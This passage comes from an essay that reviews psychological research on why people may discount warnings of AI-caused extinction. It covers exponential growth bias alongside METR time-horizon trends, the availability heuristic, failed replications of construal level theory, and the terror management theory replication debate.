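METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks.

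Suppose a system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It reaches two hours after four months, four hours after eight, and 64 hours after two years. Someone who assumes the system will keep gaining one hour every four months will expect it to reach only seven hours after two years. Her mistake is hard to notice early on, because after eight months she expects three hours and the true figure is four.

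The choice of doubling time matters even more. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at three of the published or rounded rates.

| Doubling time | Growth if doubling continues | Growth if the first gain repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 295-fold | 9-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 7-fold |
| 196 days | 13-fold | 5-fold |

Even a person who understands exponential growth may have little idea what to expect, because the forecast depends heavily on which years she uses to estimate the growth rate. Measurement errors matter less. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the values double every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress.

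METR can no longer follow the trend with much confidence. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The tasks are mostly self-contained computing problems with a clear test of success, which many real jobs lack, and a system that fails half the time is of little use where mistakes have serious consequences. The time horizon also doesn't show whether a system would try to harm anyone or could succeed, so nobody can use the trend to predict a date for extinction.

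### No extinction to recall

Even someone with an excellent forecast of what AI will be able to do would have no past case to help her judge whether it could kill everyone. People tend to judge how likely something is by the examples that come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky's point that nobody remembers an extinction rests on this heuristic.

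Availability may also contribute to exponential growth bias. Timmers and Wagenaar cite an experiment in which people estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much more accurately than 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8. Both products equal 40,320, but the first begins with large numbers, which make a large answer easier to anticipate. Exponential growth, like the second product, begins with small numbers, which make its later size hard to anticipate.

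Experience can make up for some of this. Teichman and Zamir describe a study in which Israelis, who had lived through hyperinflation, judged exponential price rises better than Canadians did. In another, people predicted the next number in a series 100 times, learning the correct answer after each attempt, and were very accurate. When they had to predict two steps ahead before learning the answers, their errors were still small but about ten times as large. Nobody can practise predicting human extinction this way, because no forecaster would survive to learn the answer.

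Smaller disasters are a poor guide to larger ones, and may even mislead. Yudkowsky's chapter mentions research on flood plains, where people seem to think they needn't worry about losses greater than those from floods they have recently experienced.

Humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural hazards. If asteroids, volcanoes and the like had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, our species would have had only about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably much lower. (Some philosophers would discount even this evidence, because only survivors are able to look back on a record.)

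A short record without disaster is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose we think a new technology is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. We would be certain to survive the first ten years if it is harmless, and would have about a 90% chance of surviving them if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, ten years without extinction lower the probability that the technology is dangerous only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 290 years. The same calculation gives 31% for nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years.

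Survival is even weaker evidence of safety if the technology keeps changing. People who worry about AI mostly fear systems more capable than the ones we have. Both they and people who think AI is safe expect humanity to survive until such systems exist, so our survival so far doesn't show which group is right. Those who believe AI is dangerous still need some other argument for that view.

### Experts and the bend in the curve

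Training seems to help only a little. Teichman and Zamir report that advanced students of economics and business who had taken relevant courses still underestimated exponential growth, though less than other students. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between accuracy and either age or education.

Specialists seem to underestimate progress in AI as well. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some experts may have expected a slowdown that hasn't come. Difficulty with arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because most of these experts must know what repeated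 doubling does. AI systems that do well on benchmarks may not do equally well at work, so the experts may prove less wrong about AI's effects than about its test scores.

Forecasts of human population have been both too low and too high. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts that Raymond Pearl and others in the twentieth century assumed growth would level off at a ceiling, and the population passed each ceiling they predicted. More than 30 years after Pearl, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve with no ceiling, on which the population doubled faster and faster and became infinite on 13 November 2026. But growth slowed in the late twentieth century, and the model in *Footprints to singularity* puts the peak within ten years.

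Rapid technological growth can also slow down. Energy use per person grew exponentially for a couple of centuries, then leveled off around 1970, according to The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology. Its author says individual technologies tend to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential only at the start. Yet a series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth for a whole economy. AI could similarly keep improving after one training method reaches its limits, if developers find another.

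Some of what experimenters count as bias may therefore be sensible. Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in *Intuition and exponential growth* that a model in which growth levels off may be more appropriate over the long run. A participant who gave a low forecast for pollution, for example, may have expected governments to act before it rose a hundredfold. But expecting growth to level off can't excuse errors about a savings account with a fixed interest rate, or about the number of people who had already caught a virus.

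Predicting that growth will slow is much easier than predicting when. In a discussion of *all exponentials are eventually s curves* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that forecasts of when growth will slow are usually "really far off", and that a useful forecast needs a principled reason for placing the limit at a particular point. Another replied that a model that includes the slowdown is still better, because we know the slowdown will come.

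The philosopher Toby Ord does give a reason for his forecast of "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues in a series of essays on AI and computing power that recent gains have required increases in computing that developers can't sustain for long. If the four-month doubling continued for one more year and then stopped, the horizon would be 8 times as long as it is now. The person who expected 7-fold growth over two years would be almost exactly right, even though she had misunderstood how the growth worked.

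## How distance in time affects attention

People may ignore a danger because it seems far away, even when they have a good forecast of when it will arrive. Campaigners often assume that a closer date would make people pay attention, and construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope first tested in 1998, seems to explain why. According to the theory, we picture distant things abstractly and near things concretely, so people should find a catastrophe in 2030 easier to imagine than one in 2060. But when 78 laboratories repeated one of Liberman and Trope's first experiments, the effect was less than a tenth of its original size.

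### Near and far

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony. In the theory, an event can be psychologically distant because it is far off in time, is far away in space, involves people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen.

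Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, explain why the mind might work this way. Abstract descriptions remain useful over greater distances because they change less from one setting to another. A request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people have CDs, but people in almost any time or place could understand a request to play some music.

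The theory also predicts that when people make choices about something far away, they attend more to how desirable it is and less to how feasible it is. In one experiment that Soderberg and colleagues describe, participants rated their willingness to sign up for promotional campaigns. When a campaign was less likely to take place, they were more willing to join if it was desirable and less willing if it was merely feasible.

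This makes the theory less helpful to campaigners than it first appears. It supports their claim that a near danger is concrete, but not their further claims that a concrete danger is vivid and a vivid one feels urgent. Preventing extinction is also highly desirable but very hard, so the theory could imply that people like the cause best when the danger is far away and notice the practical obstacles as it gets closer.

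### Distance, discounting and doubt

People may also neglect a far-off danger because they value later outcomes less than earlier ones, which economists call time discounting, or because they doubt that the event will happen. Neither reason depends on how they picture the danger.

Suppose the 35-year-old woman with the pension hears about something that would cost her $10,000 in 30 years. If she discounts the future at 3% a year, the loss counts as about $4,100 today, however clearly she imagines it. If she also thinks it has only a 10% chance of happening, her expected loss is about $410. Now suppose she learns that it would happen in five years instead. Her expected loss rises to about $860, so she has reason to care twice as much even if her mental picture stays the same. (Whether anyone should discount human extinction in this way is a harder question.)

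A closer date can also make her more doubtful. She might think five years is too soon for such a thing to happen, and lower her probability from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss would then be about $345, so the more urgent warning would leave her slightly less concerned than the original one.

People may be unconcerned about a danger because they think it is far off or because they don't expect it at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that about a third of respondents expected outcomes such as mass unemployment or uncontrollable superintelligent machines. Many thought such machines were more than 20 years away. A closer date might concern people who expect the machines eventually, but those who don't would first need a reason to expect them.

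Construal level theory treats unlikelihood as a kind of distance, which makes doubt harder to separate from distance. It predicts that people picture unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) tried twice to replicate experiments that had found this, using 115 and 120 participants instead of the original 20 and 34, and found no effect either time. It seems that people can doubt an event without picturing it more vaguely.

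### The test in 78 laboratories

In the 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often (*d* = 0.92).

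Calderon and colleagues repeated this experiment and a later one about distance in space. They found no suitable experiments on the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same method to test those. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the laboratories gathered usable answers from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The participants' median age was 20, and 69% were women.

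Each person took part in one of the four experiments and saw either the near or the far version. A positive effect in the table means people chose more abstract descriptions in the far version, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near version | Far version | Original effect (*d*) | New effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new flat near one's own city | A new flat near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
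| Social | A person like oneself | A person unlike oneself | | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of getting a job and moving | The friend has a 5% chance | | 0.03 |

In the experiment on time, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. A randomly chosen person from the next-year group would give more abstract answers than a randomly chosen person from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time. With the original effect size, this would happen about 74% of the time.

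Even this small effect is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data well, runs from 0.003 to 0.16, so it only just excludes zero. About a fifth of the participants could not say afterwards when the activities were to take place. Without them, the estimate was still 0.08, but the interval included zero. The predicted effect appeared for only five of the 19 activities, and another five showed the opposite effect.

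The participants seem to have regarded next year as distant. When the researchers asked people from the other three experiments how far away the dates felt, next year felt much further away than tomorrow (*d* = 0.98). The questionnaire also wasn't obviously too crude to detect a difference, since answers in earlier tests changed a great deal when researchers told people to think abstractly or concretely (*d* = 1.42).

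Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, with people describing someone like themselves more abstractly than someone unlike themselves. Before the study began, a reviewer had warned of a possible reason: many of the abstract descriptions are more positive than the concrete ones. For "resisting temptation", participants had to choose between showing moral courage and saying "no". They apparently gave the more flattering descriptions to people like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the descriptions were, the effect of social distance disappeared (*d* = 0.006). The same correction increased the effect of time, but only to *d* = 0.12.

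### Why earlier studies found more

In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think and on the choices this is supposed to influence. But Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of the same data that corrected for publication bias and estimated an effect near zero on abstract thinking.

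The earlier experiments were also far too small. Their median sample was 70 people, but an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 requires nearly 5,000. If the true effect is that small, a typical experiment had about a 5% chance of detecting it, and many of the published successes must be partly due to luck or selective reporting. *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a critic's blog post, predicted that the multi-laboratory project would find an effect below 0.2. None of the four experiments found a larger effect in the direction the theory predicts.

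Other researchers have repeated a random selection of the published experiments, which helps answer the possible objection that the project covered only two of hundreds. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference talk, reports attempts to replicate 20 published studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, or 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below *r* = 0.1 (about *d* = 0.2). The researchers concluded only that the original studies were too small to detect the effects if they exist, not that the effects are all zero.

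### What the failures leave standing

Distance in time may still have a small effect on how people think. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, reports a preregistered experiment in which students spent a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead. The 485 students in the analysis then filled in a longer version of the same questionnaire. Those who imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day (*d* = 0.28). This estimate is much larger than 0.08, but both are uncertain, and a true effect between 0.10 and 0.16 would be compatible with both. The paper also lists an unpublished experiment with 897 people that found an effect in the opposite direction (−0.18).

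Defenders of the theory have criticized the 78-laboratory project in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They say that many participants were inattentive or answered in a non-native language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the differences in distance were weak or confusing. They also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new experiment, and found an effect of time in both.

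Some of these criticisms don't seem strong enough to explain the result. Leaving out people who failed the comprehension check barely changed the estimates, and Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that country or language mattered. Laboratories where the far version felt especially far did not find larger effects. But the people who judged how far away it felt did not take part in that experiment, so the defenders reasonably object that nobody checked the actual manipulation.

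Another possibility is that people respond more to a change in distance than to distance itself. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* reports that time did affect how abstractly people described events when each person considered both near and distant ones. Considering both may be closer to the situation of someone who has long expected powerful AI in 2060 and now hears that it may come in 2030. However, it also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers hope to find.

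None of these experiments asked about disasters or compared dates decades apart. Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on the gap between the two dates, so a 30-year gap might matter more than a one-year gap. The large replication also did not test whether distance affects choices. Distance might still affect them, since discounting and doubt can change what people do without changing how abstractly they think.

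*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the project, recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them right or wrong. That seems sensible for psychologists, but the best current estimates of the effect are too small to be useful to campaigners, who might do better to describe the danger concretely. Telling people how to think changed their answers far more than giving them a different date did, but thinking concretely about a danger may not make people feel more urgency.

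### Hearing that AI will come sooner

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether giving people a closer date for AI makes them more worried. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth received no forecast.

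In the forecasts, experts thought that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining workers, limiting automation and paying everyone a basic income.

The earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group that had not read one, but no difference in policy preferences.

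UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss by itself. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this result and with the paper's summary. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a date only a few years away.

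The earlier dates could have had so little effect because people found them less credible. At a discount rate of 3% a year, losing a job in 2030 counts about 2.4 times as much as losing it in 2060. But if people think the 2030 forecast is less than half as likely to come true, their doubt can cancel the extra weight. Self-interest should favour the earlier date even more strongly than discounting does, since many of today's workers will have retired by 2060, including the woman with the pension, who will be 69.

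This explanation is speculative, because the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The result for 2060 may also be partly chance. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another does not, even if the two groups do not differ significantly from each other. UC Merced reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates, but this doesn't show that they were less alarmed.

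The experiment could also easily have missed an effect as small as the one that the 78 laboratories found for time. If its four groups were about equal in size, each had some 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would often miss an effect below about *d* = 0.16. The experiment would probably have detected a large increase in urgency.

A more serious problem is that people hardly changed their own forecasts. Those who read about rapid progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the difference was not meaningful. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people react to hearing an early date, and much weaker evidence of how they react to believing one. It is still useful to anyone who issues warnings, since an audience may hear the date and not accept it.

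Menon and Zhang asked about employment, and the answers may not apply to extinction. People who lose their jobs can retrain or receive financial help, and some may expect other people's jobs to go first. Nothing comparable is possible if everyone dies. People might find an early date for extinction more frightening than an early date for unemployment, or even less credible.

The answers also date from March 2024, when people had seen much less of what AI can do. Readers today might find a forecast for 2030 more credible than the participants did. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out, preferably asking people whether they believed the date.

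### The comparison with climate change

Researchers have studied psychological distance for longer in connection with climate change. *Climate Change From a Distance* applies the theory's four kinds of distance to it. People can differ in when and where they expect the effects, whom they expect to be harmed, and whether they expect any effects at all. Campaigners wanted to make the problem feel closer, presumably because they thought people who expect climate change to mainly harm strangers in other countries in 2100 would care more if shown how it could flood their own town next year.

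But that argument assumes that most people see climate change as distant. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed opinion polls and earlier studies and concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and affecting the place where they live. They also found no consistent evidence that people do more about it when they see it as closer. If they are right, distance can't be the main reason people don't do more.

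Menon and Zhang place their result in this wider literature, in which researchers find that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it. People can accept that a danger is near and still dislike the proposed remedy, distrust the government that would carry it out, or think their own contribution makes no difference.

Climate change is an imperfect comparison for AI. People can already see heatwaves and floods, and scientists have temperature records going back well over a century. People have no comparable experience of AI causing human extinction, and many of the Swedish respondents thought that uncontrollable AI was more than 20 years away. There may therefore be more distance left to reduce with AI, and campaigners would find it harder to reduce because they can't point to a local example and must ask people to trust a forecast.

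Some evidence does link nearness with support for action, notably the survey by Billet and his colleagues of beliefs about the end of the world. Respondents who thought the end was near may have supported action for that reason, but they already held that belief before the survey. Participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, had only just read an early date, and they mostly kept their own forecasts.

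An earlier date by itself therefore probably creates little urgency. It may have more effect on people who believe it, since they no longer discount the loss over decades, but no experiment has shown this for extinction. Someone warning others that AI could kill everyone by 2035 would have to persuade them first that AI could do it at all, and then that it could happen so soon. The second claim needs its own evidence, and people who find it far-fetched may become more doubtful about the first.

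## What reminders of death do to judgment

A warning that AI could kill everyone by 2035 is also a reminder to each listener that they may be dead by then. Some campaigners believe this is why people turn away. The research usually cited for that belief is terror management theory, which tries to explain how people cope with knowing that they will die. Its best-known prediction is that people hold more tightly to their culture and values after a reminder of death. Psychologists have published some 800 studies of this prediction, but when many laboratories tested it together, they found no clear effect.

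### How the theory works

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986, drawing on the writings of Ernest Becker. Humans want to stay alive, as other animals do, but they also know they will die, and that knowledge could cause overwhelming anxiety. According to the theory, people keep the anxiety down by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and offers some way to outlast death. This can be a literal afterlife, as in some religions, or a symbolic one through a nation, a family or a body of work, in which part of a person seems to live on.

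In the theory, a person must also feel that she lives up to her culture's standards, and self-esteem is the sign that she does. *Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) adds close relationships as a source of protection.

When someone becomes aware of her own death, she is thought to deal first with the thought itself, by distracting herself or deciding that she is healthy and has decades left. After a few minutes she no longer thinks about death consciously, but the idea still comes to mind easily. She then defends herself indirectly, by praising her culture, condemning its critics or finding reasons to feel good about herself. This supposedly restores her sense that her life has lasting value, though it won't help her live longer.

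Suppose the woman with the pension reads a warning about AI. She might immediately tell herself that such things never happen, and pick up her phone. Ten minutes later, she might judge a foreigner more harshly than usual for criticizing her country. Campaigners complain only about the first reaction. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) points out that experimenters have mostly studied the second. Even if those experiments had all succeeded, they would be weak evidence that people refuse to consider a warning.

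### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, participants answer two questions in writing. One group describes how the thought of their own death makes them feel, and then what they think will happen to them as they die and afterwards. The other group answers the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but rarely life-threatening. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, so that any immediate defences against thoughts of death can fade.

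Finally, participants read an essay, supposedly by an immigrant, that criticizes the United States, and rate its author from 1 to 7 on questions such as how much they like him. If people who wrote about death give lower ratings, the researchers count the difference as worldview defence. In another version, participants set bail of up to $1,000 for a woman arrested for prostitution, which the researchers assume offends American values.

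Dental pain is a useful control because it shows whether discomfort alone could explain the result. It doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the uncertainty or separation from other people that thinking about death also involves. Hart (2019), in the *Handbook of Terror Management Theory*, reviews rival theories in which death is only one of several threats that make people defensive.

In 2010, Brian Burke and his colleagues combined 277 experiments from 164 papers and found an average effect of *r* = 0.35, or a *d* of about 0.75. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would show the predicted reaction more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 70% of the time. Supporters drew large conclusions from these experiments. In-Mind's *Penetrating the Circle of Death*, for example, says the experiments amply demonstrate how concerns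 about mortality can contribute to risky and destructive actions.

But the typical experiment had only about 28 people in each group, so publication bias could have greatly inflated the 2010 average. If the true effect was 0.2 and journals printed only significant results in the predicted direction, the published effects would average about 0.66, not far below what Burke and his colleagues found.

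Some later, larger experiments found no effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad preregistered two, one with 101 students in Norway and one with 784 Americans online. Writing about death did not make either group more patriotic. In the Norwegian experiment, the researchers also measured heart rate and how quickly people responded to words about death, and found no sign of the predicted effects.

Treger and colleagues ran five studies to extend the basic effect rather than test it, and each began with the standard writing task. None reproduced the expected pattern, and the combined effect did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the studies, but they expected the effect to appear, so they had little reason to design them to fail.

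### Many Labs 4

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tried to determine whether replications fail because the people who run them lack expertise. Twenty-one American laboratories, with 2,220 participants, repeated an experiment that Greenberg and his colleagues had published in 1994. A randomly chosen half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, without asking experts. The others followed a procedure that the organizers had developed with several of the original researchers, which included unpublished, informal tips.

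The organizers expected the advice to help, but neither set of laboratories found that writing about death made people prefer a pro-American essay writer to an anti-American one. In the version published by Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), which covers 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions, the overall effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). A study of this size would very likely have detected an effect of 0.75.

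Defenders of the theory disputed which laboratories and participants the analysis should include. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) responded by repeating the analysis under many inclusion rules, each time comparing how well models with and without an effect fitted the data. Most comparisons favoured the model without an effect. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 depending on the rule, but none was close to the original result.

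The timing may have mattered more. The laboratories collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, before and after the election of Donald Trump. At least one of the original authors had said they would not run the study then, according to a blog post by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019). The election could plausibly have changed how Americans reacted to praise or criticism of their country. But it can't explain the failure in Norway, where Sætrevik and Sjåstad tested their students in autumn 2015.

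### What 800 studies add up to

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, analysed between 643 and 825 published studies, depending on the method. Different corrections for publication bias gave conflicting results. The researchers concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, that the effects vary greatly, and that most of the studies were too small. Many individual findings may be false. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume an effect of *r* = 0.18, which is half the 2010 estimate and accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's responses.

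Even if the average effect of death reminders is 0.18, the effect may vary widely between experiments. In the model behind that figure, 95% of the true effects lie between *r* = −0.47 and 0.66, so a new experiment could find a strong effect in the predicted direction, a fairly strong one in the opposite direction, or none. Such variation would make the theory hard to apply to a new case such as extinction.

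Replication Index, a blog that criticizes research practices in psychology, reads the same data much more harshly. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) looks at how far the published results exceed the threshold for significance. If most of them only just exceed it, researchers probably ran many other studies that failed. Chen and colleagues had used this method, called z-curve, to estimate that only 8% of all the studies would produce a significant result, counting those that nobody published. The confidence interval ran from 5% to 17%, and chance alone would produce 5%. The blog therefore argues that more than 800 significant results can't rule out the possibility that all of them are false positives. *An Average Power Primer* (2026) repeats this argument. (Failing to rule out a possibility is different from showing that it is true.)

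*Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, a later post on the Replication Index blog, claims that the methods disagreed because of a coding error. According to the post, *F* values were recorded as *t* values in the data that Chen and colleagues used for effect sizes, but not in the data they used for z-curve. Studies may report either value, and when there are two groups, *F* is the square of *t*. If a study's *t* is 3, its *F* is 9, and recording the 9 as a *t* makes the effect look three times as large. The table gives the average effect, in standard deviations, before and after the blog's correction.

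| Method | Original coding | Corrected coding |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model, which estimates how many non-significant results are missing | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Regression, which estimates what a study with no sampling error would find | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| z-curve, as used by the blog to estimate effect sizes | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The corrected estimates are much closer together, which makes the explanation plausible. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) had also traced the disagreement to different datasets. But these calculations come from one critic's blog, whereas Chen and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal and shared their data, so other researchers can check the claim. The blog's own z-curve estimate also has a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.19, so a small average effect is still possible.

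The two sides differ less in practice than the tone of their argument suggests. An *r* of 0.18 is a *d* of about 0.37, and an experiment would need nearly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Chen and colleagues recommend 200. If the true *d* is only 0.15, each group would need about 700. The usual groups of 28 were far too small to detect either effect reliably.

An earlier review, *The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017), covered studies of fear and conservatism with 134 samples and nearly 370,000 people. Reminders of death made people slightly more conservative (*r* = 0.08 to 0.13), but people who feared death more were not reliably more conservative. We would expect them to be if a lasting fear of death shaped people's politics in the way the theory suggests.

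### Does the procedure explain the failures?

Defenders often say that the effect depends on doing the experiment properly. Treger and colleagues, who do not reject the theory, describe how an early failure led researchers to refine their methods. Death reminders now had to be subtle or personal, because a blatant one, or one that encouraged rational thinking, could prevent the effect, and the delay had to be long enough. Chen and colleagues likewise advise replicators to follow expert guidance strictly.

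There is some evidence for this view. An earlier version of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, which covered 860 studies, found that studies with more than one delay before the final measure had greater statistical power. Chen and colleagues also note that the effects in Many Labs 4 were slightly larger in the laboratories that had followed the original authors' advice. However, the published studies with several delays may have differed in other ways, and the laboratories that followed the advice still did not find a clear effect.

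The defence also becomes less convincing each time its defenders add a new condition to explain a failed replication. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff argue that a competent researcher should be able to repeat an experiment from the published article and other available sources. They asked for a convincing new demonstration of the basic effect in a registered report. Defenders could make their case much stronger by specifying the right delay, wording and political climate before anyone collects the data.

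The delay is the easiest of these conditions to test. According to the theory, people suppress thoughts of death at first, but the thoughts return a few minutes later. If so, people who write about death should have more death-related words in mind after a delay than immediately afterward. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,415 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries.

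The students wrote about either death or dental pain. Some then went straight to one of two word tasks, while the others first read a short article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions on it. In one task, students filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be about death. For example, COFF_ _ can become "coffin" or "coffee", and SK_ _L can become "skull" or "skill". In the other task, students made five words out of a set of letters.

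Students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six students. In the second task the difference was 0.06, and both differences were statistically significant. Scores on the first task typically had a standard deviation of around one word, so the effect was only about 0.17 standard deviations.

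The delay weakened the effect. Among students who had written about death, those who then spent a few minutes reading an article about a hotel completed, on average, 0.20 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the task. If people suppressed the thought of death and it then returned, the theory predicts that the delay would strengthen the effect. A weaker effect is what we would expect if the thought simply faded. Rife and colleagues suggest that the whole result may be ordinary priming, in which thinking about a subject brings related words to mind, just as writing about dental pain might make "tooth" easier to think of.

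This result therefore counts somewhat against the claim that people resist reasoning about extinction. Suppression is the part of the theory closest to what campaigners describe, and the students showed no sign of it when they had just written about their deaths. But they had agreed to take part and had to write about the subject, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they are free to avoid it. Research on how people avoid bad news in general is better suited to that question.

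Rife and colleagues did not measure whether death-related thoughts changed anyone's values. Their findings and those of Many Labs 4 can both be right, since thinking of the word "coffin" need not make anyone more patriotic. Rife and colleagues also raise the possibility, more favourable to the theory, that the writing task is too weak to trigger a defence. In the second word task, only 23% of the students who had just written about death produced even one death-related word. If worldview defence requires much stronger thoughts of death, the large replications could have missed it. But the same weakness would count against the hundreds of earlier studies that used the task and reported large effects.

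### From one's own death to everyone's

Fear of death can explain why people neglect extinction only if a warning about extinction reminds them of their own deaths, the reminder makes them defensive, and their defensiveness leads them to give the warning less weight. The theory's standard experiments test only part of this sequence.

A warning of near-term extinction seems likely to remind people of their own death, because those who expect to be alive in 2035 would die in an extinction that year. But people may not make that connection. A typical warning contains dates, percentages and arguments about machines, whereas the writing task asks people to imagine the death of their own body. A listener may think about her children instead, or wonder whether the speaker understands computers. If she imagines the extinction happening in 2300, it wouldn't involve her own death.

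One of Treger and colleagues' studies compared the two kinds of reminder. They recruited 203 Americans on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 35 cents each. Of these, 55 wrote about their own death, 47 about all human life suddenly coming to an end, 60 about losing all their friends and family, and 41 about dental pain. The researchers expected writing about the end of humanity to produce about as much worldview defence as writing about one's own death.

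The researchers found no differences between the groups that wrote about the end of humanity, the loss of loved ones and dental pain, so they combined the three. People who had written about their own death set an average bail of $383 for a woman arrested for prostitution, compared with $328 in the combined group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups rated an anti-American author almost identically, at 3.55 and 3.56.

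In one further analysis, which took age into account, people who had written about the end of humanity judged the author more harshly than people who had written about their own death. This difference was probably due to chance, because it was one of many comparisons, the statistical model as a whole was not significant, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. If the difference were real, a warning of extinction might make people more defensive than a reminder of their own death.

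The study was also too small to show that thinking about extinction has no effect. With 47 people in one group and 41 in the other, it could reliably detect a difference between extinction and dental pain only if the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, which is several times larger than anything the large replications have found. Treger and colleagues measured bail and ratings of an author, so their results don't show whether writing about extinction made anyone think of their own death.

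The last step, from defensiveness to neglect, is hard to derive even from the theory. Delayed defences are supposed to make people live up to whatever their culture values, which may include protecting others. Sætrevik and Sjåstad used the theory to predict that people would share more of an imaginary lottery prize with non-relatives, to be remembered after death. They found no effect, but the prediction shows that the theory does not always imply selfishness or indifference. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, examined the related idea that people follow whichever social norm is on their minds when they think about death. They concluded that testing this idea requires larger, preregistered experiments and a more specific theory.

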